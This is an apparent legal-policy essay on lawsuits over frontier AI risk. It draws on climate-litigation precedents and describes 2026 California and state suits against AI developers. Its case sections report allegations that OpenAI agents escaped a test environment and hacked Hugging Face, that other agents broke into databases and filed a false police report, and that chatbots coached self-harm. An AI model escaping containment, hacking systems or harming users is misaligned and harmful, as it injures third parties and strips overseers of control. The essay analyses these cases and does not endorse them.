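Displacement may also be reversible. The Trump administration has moved to withdraw the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, arguing that the Clean Air Act does not let the agency regulate vehicles because of climate change. If judges accept that argument for power stations too, it will be harder to argue that the Act displaces nuisance claims.

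### What federal pre-emption would do to AI claims

The American dispute over AI is mostly about state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal statute that would override many of them.

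Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can cancel a state law, so an executive order cannot. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, doubts that any agency has such power over state AI laws. It has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

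In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws related to AI development, which would probably include rules on catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. There was still no comprehensive federal AI statute in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and Congress does not appear to have passed one since.

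If Congress did pass such a bill, claims under a state's AI statute would be the most at risk. The four advocacy groups are using California's Unfair Competition Law against five AI companies. A claim under that law can rest on breaches of other laws, but not of a law that Congress has pre-empted.

The wording of a federal statute could decide whether it pre-empts ordinary negligence and nuisance claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a statute barring states from adding "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred an injured patient's negligence claim, because an award of damages imposes a requirement just as a regulation does. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court let a widower sue the maker of the engine whose propeller had killed his wife, because the statute barred a state "law or regulation" on boat safety but elsewhere preserved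 common-law claims. Campaigners who cannot stop a pre-emption bill could still ask for a clause preserving common-law claims, like the one in the boating statute.

Pre-emption could also defeat a claim against a state government. Suppose residents used their state constitution, as the claimants in *Held v. Montana* did, to argue that the state had failed to protect them from frontier AI. The state would reply that Congress had taken away its power to regulate developers. Only the federal government could then regulate them, and *DeShaney* protects it from most claims of this kind.

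Many American states give injured people only two or three years to sue, so a bill that blocked lawsuits for three years could cause some people to lose their claims permanently unless it also paused those deadlines.

### Germany: a statute strengthened, then weakened

A statute can also give claimants something to enforce. Germany's 2019 climate statute required emissions to fall 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits for each part of the economy until then. In *Neubauer*, the Federal Constitutional Court found that the emissions allowed before 2030 would use up most of the country's remaining carbon budget, so people would later face drastic restrictions on their freedom. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify what would happen after 2030.

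The government acted much faster. The judges published their decision on 29 April 2021, the cabinet approved an amendment within two weeks, and parliament passed it in June. The amendment raised the 2030 target to 65%, added an 88% target for 2040 and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The judges had not ordered a higher 2030 target or an earlier neutrality date.

Parliament also faced other pressure to act. The EU had agreed a tougher target a week before the ruling, so Germany would have had to do more anyway. A federal election was due in September, and the Greens were near the top of the polls. The ruling probably influenced parliament's decision to act that summer more than it influenced the figures it chose.

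The 2019 statute also contained a duty that campaigners could easily enforce. If a sector exceeded its yearly limit, the responsible ministry had three months to propose an emergency programme. Transport exceeded its limit repeatedly, and two environmental groups sued. In November 2023 the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg ordered the government to adopt programmes for transport and buildings.

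By then the governing parties had agreed to change the rule, and the amendment took effect in July 2024. The government now has to act only if official projections show, two years in a row, that the country as a whole will exceed its total allowance up to 2030. If transport alone exceeds its limit in a given year, the government no longer has to act. The amendment removed the duty that the claimants had just enforced, although the ruling did not cause the amendment.

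Parliament kept the long-term targets but abandoned the rule that forced a particular ministry to act soon. In 2025 it wrote the 2045 date into the constitution, though only to describe the purpose of a new €500 billion investment fund.

An AI statute could give claimants similar grounds to sue. Legislators might define the models it covers by the amount of computation used in training, and developers might later build equally dangerous models with less. In a country whose constitution obliges the state to protect life, a claimant could ask the court to order parliament to revise the statute, as in *Neubauer*. The German experience also suggests that after a government loses a case, it will most want to repeal the provisions that are most useful to claimants, such as a duty on the government to intervene within weeks when a model fails a safety test.

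### Switzerland: slow compliance

Two months after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older women, both chambers of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations against the judgment. The vote was 31 to 11 in the upper house and 111 to 72 in the lower house. They accused the Court of inappropriate judicial activism and said that Switzerland did not need to do more because its policy already met the judgment's requirements. In August 2024 the Federal Council, the country's government, took much the same view and criticised the Court for letting associations bring climate claims.

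The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, first asks a government for either an action plan, which describes what the government will do, or an action report, in which the government states that it has already done everything necessary and invites the Committee to close the case. Switzerland sent an action report in October 2024, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space, Take 2* explains. The government relied mainly on two laws due to take effect in January 2025, including a revised statute on carbon dioxide that aimed to halve emissions by 2030. Parliament had passed that revision in March 2024, a few weeks before the judgment.

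The main dispute was over the missing carbon budget. In the action report, the government again pointed to the variety of methods for calculating one, an argument the judges had already rejected. Campaign groups objected that Switzerland had merely added up the emissions its existing targets would permit. They calculated that under those targets Switzerland would use up even the most generous fair share before the end of 2032.

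In March 2025 the Committee refused to close the case. It welcomed the new laws and asked the Swiss authorities to show that their method relied on a quantified limit, "through a carbon budget or otherwise" (Council of Europe, *H46-30 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, 2025).

The second decision, in September 2025, was better for the government. In the Council of Europe's *H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), the Committee noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". The Committee thus seems to have accepted a figure that the claimants considered worthless. It also stopped examining how Switzerland was adapting to climate change and consulting the public. But it invited the government to consider an independent body to monitor climate policy, and asked for updates on how Swiss courts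 were treating associations.

The government told the Committee on 30 September 2026 that it would not set up such a body. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment.

The Committee's third decision, published on 4 December 2026, again kept the case open. Ministers saw a risk that Switzerland would miss its 2030 target and asked how the government planned to meet it. They welcomed an outside expert report the government had commissioned on monitoring its climate policy, but wanted to know how the government would strengthen its existing arrangements instead of creating a new body, according to Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*. Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026) reported that the next review could be as late as December 2027.

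In Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026), the claimants and their supporters treat the decision as a clear finding that Switzerland is not complying. The Committee has been more cautious. More than two and a half years after the judgment, the Committee has got the government to produce a figure, commission a report and keep explaining itself, but not to adopt a tougher target.

A government that lost an AI case at Strasbourg could likewise send the Committee of Ministers a list of existing laws, and an EU state would presumably start with the AI Act. Many of the governments represented on the Committee would have done no more about frontier AI than the state under review. With a year or more between reviews, developers could release several new models before the Committee decided whether the government's first response was good enough.

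### New Zealand: abolishing the claim before trial

In 2019 Mike Smith, a Māori climate campaigner, sued some of New Zealand's biggest emitters, including the dairy company Fonterra and the fuel company Z Energy. He claimed negligence, public nuisance and breach of a new duty, which he asked the judges to create, covering damage to the climate system. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let all three claims go to trial, without deciding whether any of them was right.

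On 18 August 2026 New Zealand's parliament voted 67 to 53 to end the case, and the new Act became law on 24 August. It stops any court from holding any person, including the government, liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence and nuisance) for the effects of greenhouse gas emissions on the climate. It covers current and future claims, so the trial scheduled for April 2027 will not take place, according to Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I*. Bookman (2026), in *New Zealand’s Shameful Climate Tort Law*, calls it the first national law to rule out such liability comprehensively.

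Ministers said they were protecting parliament's role. In the New Zealand Government's *Government clarifies climate change tort law* (2026), Justice Minister Paul Goldsmith argued that the litigation could produce a second set of rules contradicting the country's climate statute and emissions trading scheme, and that the uncertainty was discouraging investment. This is a serious argument, because judges deciding a negligence case cannot easily design an emissions policy, and the Australian judges in *Sharma* and *Pabai* had similar concerns. But as the Labour MP Camilla Belich pointed out, the government could have let the case finish, and parliament could still have legislated if the result was unworkable.

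Documents disclosed in the lawsuit also showed how the idea reached the government. In mid-2024, staff from Fonterra and Z Energy gave the prime minister's chief policy adviser a briefing note and a two-sentence amendment for parliament to pass. The prime minister's office did not release the note when a campaign group requested such material, and in July 2026 the Chief Ombudsman ruled that the office had breached the Official Information Act, according to NEWS WIRE's *Parliament votes 67 to 53 to end climate lawsuits* (2026). The opposition raised these disclosures in the debate, but they did not stop the bill.

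Experts consulted by the justice ministry had warned that the ban on climate-related tort claims would make New Zealand a "global outlier" and increase uncertainty, according to Drilled's *New Zealand to Become First Country in the World*. Before November's general election, Labour promised to repeal the Act if it returned to government. Linklaters' *New Zealand introduces statutory bar on climate change related tort* reports that politicians have also proposed bars on climate liability in Germany and the United States.

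The Act is worse for later claimants than a defeat at trial would have been, because Smith could have appealed a trial judge's ruling, but the Act binds every court and covers every emitter, including companies he never sued. Bookman concludes that climate lawyers must consider whether a claim can withstand a political response as well as succeed in court.

The Act covers only tort claims. Smith has a separate case against the government, based on public law, the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act and the Treaty of Waitangi, an 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The Supreme Court heard that case from 17 to 19 August, and parliament abolished his claim against the companies during the hearing. Linklaters listed the judgment as pending. The University of Auckland's *Climate law tests NZ’s international commitments* (2026) reports that Smith had also asked the High Court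 in July to declare that the government's decision to introduce the bill was unlawful.

This is an argument for suing a state over rights rather than a company over negligence, though its strength varies by country. New Zealand judges, for instance, cannot strike down a statute for breaching the Bill of Rights Act.

| Basis of the claim | How legislators can respond | Climate example |
|---|---|---|
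| Judge-made law, such as negligence | Abolish it by ordinary statute, sometimes for pending cases too | New Zealand, 2026 |
| A duty in a statute | Amend or repeal the duty | Germany, 2024 |
| A national constitution | Repair the statute, or amend the constitution, usually with a special majority | Germany, 2021 |
| The European Convention | Comply slowly, or in the extreme case leave the treaty | Switzerland, since 2024 |

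AI companies have good reason to seek a law like New Zealand's. In June 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill to protect AI developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish certain technical information. The bill is much narrower than New Zealand's ban, but a large negligence suit over catastrophic risk would help the bill's supporters argue for broader protection, even if the suit had little chance of success.

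### Lawsuits against safety measures

Opponents of regulation go to court too. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government was planning. The US Justice Department investigated whether the agreement broke competition law. It dropped the investigation in February 2020 without action, but in the meantime other carmakers had a reason not to join. West Virginia, other states and coal companies had more success in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Supreme Court held that the EPA could not make electricity companies shift from coal to cleaner sources without clearer permission from Congress.

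On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers brought a similar competition claim against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

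American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that claimants must allege facts suggesting an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Companies may also jointly ask the government for regulation, even if it would limit competition. If the executives were only calling for a law, the claim looks weak.

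The companies would be at greater legal risk if they had privately agreed to delay their models, because good intentions might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful in that market, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI developer could expect a similar answer if it argued that competing to build models quickly was dangerous.

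Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage companies from talking to each other. Legislators could remove much of this problem by requiring every developer to pause or run the same test, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A rights-based suit that led a government to impose such a rule would therefore help companies that want to slow down but fear being sued for agreeing among themselves to do so.

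Challenges to state AI laws could do more lasting damage. Addicting Info describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. That law mainly addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it might not directly affect catastrophic risk. The federal task force can also argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on how farmers keep pigs.

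Free speech may be the stronger ground for a legal challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online businesses assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The judges thought the state was forcing companies to express opinions on a controversial subject. Three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handle categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation.

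A developer could use both rulings to challenge California's law on frontier AI, which makes companies publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The state could answer that a company's testing procedures are facts about a dangerous product, not opinions about other people's speech. The state's argument seems stronger, but if it failed, lawmakers throughout the Ninth Circuit would find it hard to require published safety reports. People suing over AI risk would lose a source of evidence and one of the most modest remedies they could request.

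### Would a pending suit help an AI bill?

People who think litigation creates pressure can cite Germany, where the government did more than the judges had required. American vaccine law is an older example. In the early 1980s parents increasingly sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, and several manufacturers left the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault compensation scheme and requiring doctors to report suspected injuries. In return, it limited the manufacturers' liability, which prevented many future lawsuits.

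Switzerland and New Zealand are evidence for the opposite view, that a lawsuit hardens positions. In both countries, politicians who disliked the claims turned the debate from climate policy to who makes the law, which was an easier argument for them to win. A parliament that might have supported stricter rules on their merits may reject them if they look like orders from a court.

The difference between these countries probably has more to do with the courts' power over legislators than with how persuasive the courts were. German legislators could not overrule the Constitutional Court with an ordinary vote, the judges had set a deadline, and most politicians already accepted the goal. New Zealand's parliament could remove the claim by a simple majority. Switzerland could not overturn the judgment, but the Committee of Ministers had no quick way to enforce it.

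There is less evidence that legislators wait for judges. None of these climate disputes shows a parliament delaying a bill because a case was pending. The rules do not require them to wait either. Britain's House of Commons, for instance, restricts debate on active court cases but exempts legislation. A minister who wants to delay a bill can cite a lawsuit as the reason, but would probably find another reason if there were no lawsuit.

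The effect of lawsuits on the Obernolte–Trahan draft would depend on whom the claimants sued. Suits against developers under state law make federal pre-emption more valuable to the companies, which might then accept federal safety duties in exchange for it, and this could help the bill pass. Whether the bill would make anyone safer depends on how strong those duties are, and campaigners have less to bargain with once it has removed their claims. A constitutional claim against the federal government would put little pressure on Congress, which has no reason to expect the government to lose after *DeShaney*.

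In Britain, where ministers promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, a broad human rights claim could easily do more harm than good. Judges could not order the government to introduce a bill, and opponents could say campaigners were trying to use the courts to get the promised law. A request for the AI Security Institute's test results would be safer. If it succeeded, members of parliament would have new facts for the debate. Even if it failed, they could propose that the law make such results public.

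A pending bill can also weaken a lawsuit against the government, because judges would be reluctant to condemn a policy that parliament was about to change. The Dutch government defended its PFAS policy partly by pointing to the European restriction it was seeking, and a government sued over AI could point to its bill in the same way. If the bill then failed or the government withdrew it, the claimants could cite the ministers' own explanations of why the country needed it, much as Urgenda cited the Dutch minister's letter about emissions cuts.

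## The 2026 California suit to stop frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked a state trial court in San Francisco to stop five companies from building more capable AI. Their case, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, could affect anyone who later brings a similar claim against a government. The judges may have to decide whether a court can act on a catastrophe that has not happened, and government lawyers would quote their answer in later cases.

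### The parties and the order they want

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the children's online safety campaign group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, is one of their lawyers.

The plaintiffs want a two-part court order, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first part would forbid the companies to develop or deploy systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The second would forbid them to let AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones without human control.

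The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. They object to five practices, listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement;
- trying to create AI that matches people at most mental tasks (artificial general intelligence) or surpasses them (superintelligence);
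- putting powerful models into use when they could cause a catastrophe;
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers; and
- putting models into use that their developers could lose control of.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups cite actual events for the last two practices. They allege that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a protected environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out days later. The groups also describe AI agents trying to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

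The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own leaders to show the danger of catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper described harms that could permanently destroy humanity. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

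Some of these statements are weaker evidence than they sound. Altman made his before he and others founded OpenAI that December, and Amodei was giving a personal estimate. The most useful may be Anthropic's warning, in its securities filing of 10 November, that the harm from a catastrophic incident could be too great for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. The warning includes no probability, but judges generally grant an injunction only if compensation afterwards would be inadequate, and the warning suggests that it would be.

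Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. No defendant had filed a response in court by 13 November. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the first responses are unlikely to be due before mid-December.

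### Why a state court and a consumer statute

The groups do not allege that any government has failed to protect anyone's rights, so this is not a rights-based suit. They could not have sued a government under the Unfair Competition Law anyway, because a California appeal court held in 2005, in a dispute over a state milk board's advertisements, that public bodies are not "persons" who can be sued under it.

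Standing was probably one of the main reasons to sue under this statute. A private claimant must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, a condition voters added in 2004. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this condition by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. The spending must be separate from the lawsuit. The doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

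The four groups seem to have had that ruling in mind. They say they have had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the harms the companies threaten (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). This argument would have been much weaker in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something.

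Defendants can sometimes move a case from state to federal court, but generally not if the claim rests only on state law and one of them is based in the state where the case was filed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

The statute has other advantages for the groups. They need not prove that anyone was physically injured, and a judge will decide the case without a jury. They may also hope to avoid the rule that a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it has done that person special harm. By treating the nuisance as an unlawful business practice, they can argue that their diverted resources are enough to let them sue. But they cannot recover damages under the statute, which offers private claimants only an injunction or the return of their money.

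### How the case could end

A ruling by the San Francisco trial judge would bind only the parties. But if California's Court of Appeal upheld it in a published opinion, every trial court in the state would have to follow that opinion. Governments elsewhere would not have to follow it, but they could quote it.

| Outcome | Whom it would bind | How a government could cite it |
|---|---|---|
| No standing | The four groups; after an appeal, other groups relying on diverted resources | A danger that everyone shares is not a personal loss |
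| A matter for legislators | The four groups; after an appeal, most private claimants seeking similar orders | Even judges where the developers are based left AI policy to politicians |
| No unlawful practice | The four groups; after an appeal, anyone relying on the same laws | Frontier development is lawful, so a state may allow it |
| Unworkable order | The four groups; after an appeal, claimants seeking a similar limit | No court can define or supervise a limit on AI capability |
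| Settlement | Only those who sign | The companies' promises have reduced the danger |
| Partial success | The companies named in the order | Existing law already protects the public |

The companies could argue that the plaintiffs lack standing because a group that exists to campaign about AI has not diverted resources by doing so. This argument is good against the Alliance for Secure AI but weaker against Irreplaceable Education Fund, which says it moved resources from other work. The case can continue if only one of the four plaintiffs has standing. A dismissal on this ground would do little harm elsewhere, because the requirement of lost money or property is particular to this statute.

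California judges may decline to hear an unfair competition claim if the order sought would make them settle complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. An appeal court did this in 2001 in a dispute over how a health insurer paid for care. The companies can add that California's frontier AI statute does not forbid more capable models, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Swenson notes that the Democrats won back Congress in November, which may lead to federal regulation and so gives a judge another reason to decline the case.

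If the broad claim fails, it will probably be because judges leave the danger to legislators, which would also be the most useful result for a government. A rights-based claimant's one good answer would be that the public has no protection if the legislators then do nothing, which is close to what the claimant has to prove.

No California statute specifically bars companies from pursuing recursive self-improvement or superintelligence, so the groups have to rely on nuisance law or on the vaguer word "unfair". California judges have applied nuisance law to dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but by then it was well established that lead paint poisons children.

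The claim about hacking is stronger. State law prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and since January 2026 another statute has stopped AI developers from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The groups may still have to show that a company knew what its agents were doing. A judge could dismiss the claims about future systems and let those about hacking and escape go to trial.

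If the judges found that the law permits all five practices, a government might argue that it has no duty to stop lawful business. But the finding could help a rights-based claimant at least as much, because the claimant could cite it as proof that the state lacks adequate rules.

*An unworkable order.* An injunction must tell a company precisely what it may not do, because a judge can punish the company for disobeying. "More capable" is hard to define, because a new model may write better software than its predecessor but give worse medical advice. An existing model can also become more capable when its developer connects it to better tools. If each company's limit were its own best system, the order would preserve the current ranking, and the leader could keep selling a model that its rivals were forbidden to match.

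A government would cite such a ruling alongside *Juliana*, the American climate case that failed because of the remedy it sought. The ruling would have less force against a claimant who asked only for a risk assessment or a licensing scheme.

The companies might settle the case by promising outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for developers to commission outside safety checks but has no mandatory timetable or sanctions, according to EconoTimes. A settlement could turn promises like these into a contract that only the four groups could enforce.

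In a partial success, a judge might refuse to freeze development but order the companies to contain their agents better during tests. That would be a gain, but it could make a later suit against California harder to win. The state would argue that its existing law was working, much as the Dutch government pointed to its permit system to defend its PFAS policy. A government without a comparable law could not make this argument.

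### Doubts about suing over a future catastrophe

Lawyers are cautious about suits to prevent an AI disaster before it strikes. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, their answer to whether anyone can bring one is "not so fast". Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the 63-page complaint, finds the evidence that AI systems evade safety controls credible but the claims about extinction speculative. He also thinks the nonprofits too readily treat a company's incomplete understanding of its models as an inability to control them. He points out that nobody can predict everything about an aircraft or a medicine either, and that people manage those risks by testing and monitoring.

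An older case supports the doubters. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The defendants included the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the collider. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010, ruling that speculative fear of future harm does not give a person standing.

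An AI claimant could distinguish that ruling because physicists overwhelmingly considered the collider safe, while many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously. The decision is also unpublished and so not binding, but it shows that a federal court can deal briefly with a claim about the end of the world.

The Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI before the California suit also chose a federal court, so he had to meet the federal rules on standing. He sought only an order keeping OpenAI's products out of Hawaii, which was much less than the four groups sought. OpenAI could comply by blocking users there, but this would hardly reduce a worldwide danger. The suit has not kept ChatGPT out of Hawaii, and it does not appear to have set a precedent for either side. It posed little risk to other claimants unless it went to appeal.

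### Suits over harm already done

Claimants who have already suffered harm do not have to persuade a judge about what will happen. The best-known examples in AI are suits over chatbots. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, and other families followed.

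Rulings in these cases can settle questions that would also arise after a catastrophe, such as whether an AI system is a product and what care its developer owes to people the system might hurt. Courts can decide these questions on facts they can examine, such as a record of conversations. The rulings do little to clarify a state's duties, but a government would find it harder to call AI's threat to life hypothetical after a court had held a developer responsible for a death.

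This way of building precedent is slow, and defendants have some control over it. Garcia's case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the judge's reasoning. Such settlements are common because, as the American law professor Marc Galanter explained in 1974, a company that expects many similar suits can settle the ones it would probably lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful ruling.

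Public officials are harder to buy off, and several have now sued. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He filed in the same court as the four groups, under the same statute, and added a direct claim for public nuisance.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on the July attack, in which the agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards when it tested its models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its controls. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

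Bonta's position is stronger than the four groups' in several ways. The statute lets the Attorney General sue even if he has lost no money, and only public officials can seek civil penalties under it. He alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of careless testing, so he can win without proving anything about extinction. He also says AI has great potential if companies develop it safely, so a judge can rule for him without rejecting the technology.

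Other states have cited past harm in making much larger requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had given information to school shooters and offered guidance on self-harm. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the request was still pending. Eight more states sued in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

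The injuries give these states a good reason to be in court, and a judge who refused to restrict future models could still penalise OpenAI for past harm. The four groups' only fallback claim for past harm would be over the hacking incidents.

OpenAI responded to Florida's request by saying it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It resumed training on 1 October. Its spokesman also said OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". A rights-based claimant could quote that remark to a government, since only a government can make rules for every developer in its territory.

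### Nobody controls who files first

Between June and mid-November 2026, states, campaigners and customers with differing aims filed at least five sets of claims about how frontier developers should behave. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the claim by AI users in Florida and California that four of the developers illegally agreed to slow down. If the developers settled with the non-profit groups by jointly promising to slow down, those users could present the settlement as further evidence of an agreement.

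No one can choose which case an appeal court decides first. Bonta's suit may be the better one for establishing that a developer creates a public nuisance when it loses control of its agents. But if the four groups' case reached the Court of Appeal sooner, the judges would decide how nuisance law applies to AI in a dispute about stopping all frontier development. The trial judge in Bonta's case would have to follow that ruling, even though Bonta is not a party to the dispute.

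Goodwill is not enough to prevent this. Suppose ten organisations can each bring a broad claim, and each has a 10% chance in any year of wrongly concluding that the time is right. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them sues that year is about 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

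Groups have an incentive to sue early, because the first to sue gets most of the publicity and perhaps new donors, while much of the harm from a bad precedent falls on later claimants. A cautious organisation that delays its own case therefore cannot assume that the legal questions will still be unsettled when it is ready.

The American campaign for same-sex marriage had this problem even though its main legal organisations worked closely together. In 2008 they publicly advised couples not to sue in federal court because they feared a defeat at the Supreme Court. In May 2009 a new foundation with two famous lawyers, Theodore Olson and David Boies, sued over California's ban anyway. The established groups then supported the case and tried to join it, but the judge refused. The groups had no way of ensuring a good outcome, but the couples won at trial. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the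 ban's defenders had no standing to appeal, which allowed same-sex couples to marry in California but did not extend to other states.

Outsiders can still try to limit the damage from someone else's case. They can ask the court for permission to file a brief suggesting a narrow ground for dismissal. California also has an unusual procedure that lets anyone ask the state's Supreme Court to "depublish" a Court of Appeal opinion. Depublication does not change the outcome of the case, but the opinion no longer binds trial courts, and lawyers generally cannot cite it in other California cases. The Supreme Court can refuse the request, and even if it agrees, a government elsewhere could still quote the opinion in its own courts.

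## File now or wait: a worked decision

A group that wants a ruling on catastrophic AI risk can sue now, with thin evidence and untested law, or wait for better chances and risk getting the ruling too late. The simple arithmetic below shows which beliefs the decision should depend on. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

### The basic comparison

Let W be the value of a win and L the harm from an adverse precedent, in the same units. The chance of winning is p now and r after waiting, and d is the chance that the later ruling comes in time to matter.

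- Filing now is worth pW − (1 − p)L.
- Waiting is worth d[rW − (1 − r)L].

Suppose that W is 100, p is 0.1 and r is 0.3.

| | L = 40 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| File now | 10 − 36 = −26 | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 |
| Wait | d(30 − 28) = 2d | d(30 − 3.5) = 26.5d |
| Better choice | Wait | File now if d is below about 0.21 |

L, the harm a defeat does to later claimants, depends mostly on the ground of dismissal. It might be 5 if the court dismisses the case for missing evidence, but 40 or more if the court rules that the right to life does not cover AI risk. With these chances of winning, filing now has a positive value only if L is below about 11. If d is above one third, waiting is better however small L is, because the later case is three times as likely to succeed.

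### Do the chances improve with time?

The comparison assumes that waiting triples the chance of winning. American gay-rights groups made a similar bet in May 2009, when they advised couples not to bring federal marriage suits. Their joint memo, *Make Change, Not Lawsuits* (ACLU, 2009), lists four wins and five losses in state marriage cases over ten years. The groups thought that early defeats in Arizona and Indiana had contributed to narrow losses in New York, Washington and Maryland.

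The groups also said they would first win in the most favourable states and persuade the public, then go to the federal courts once a critical mass of states recognised same-sex couples. Four years later Lambda Legal, one of the groups, expected soon to have marriage suits in every part of the country, including a federal case in Nevada and another planned for Virginia (Davidson, 2013, *Marriage Equality for All*). The Supreme Court recognised the right nationwide in 2015.

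An AI group that waits needs a comparable condition, such as an agreed safety threshold, an accident with identifiable victims or a statute that gives the government a duty. Without one, r may never rise above p.

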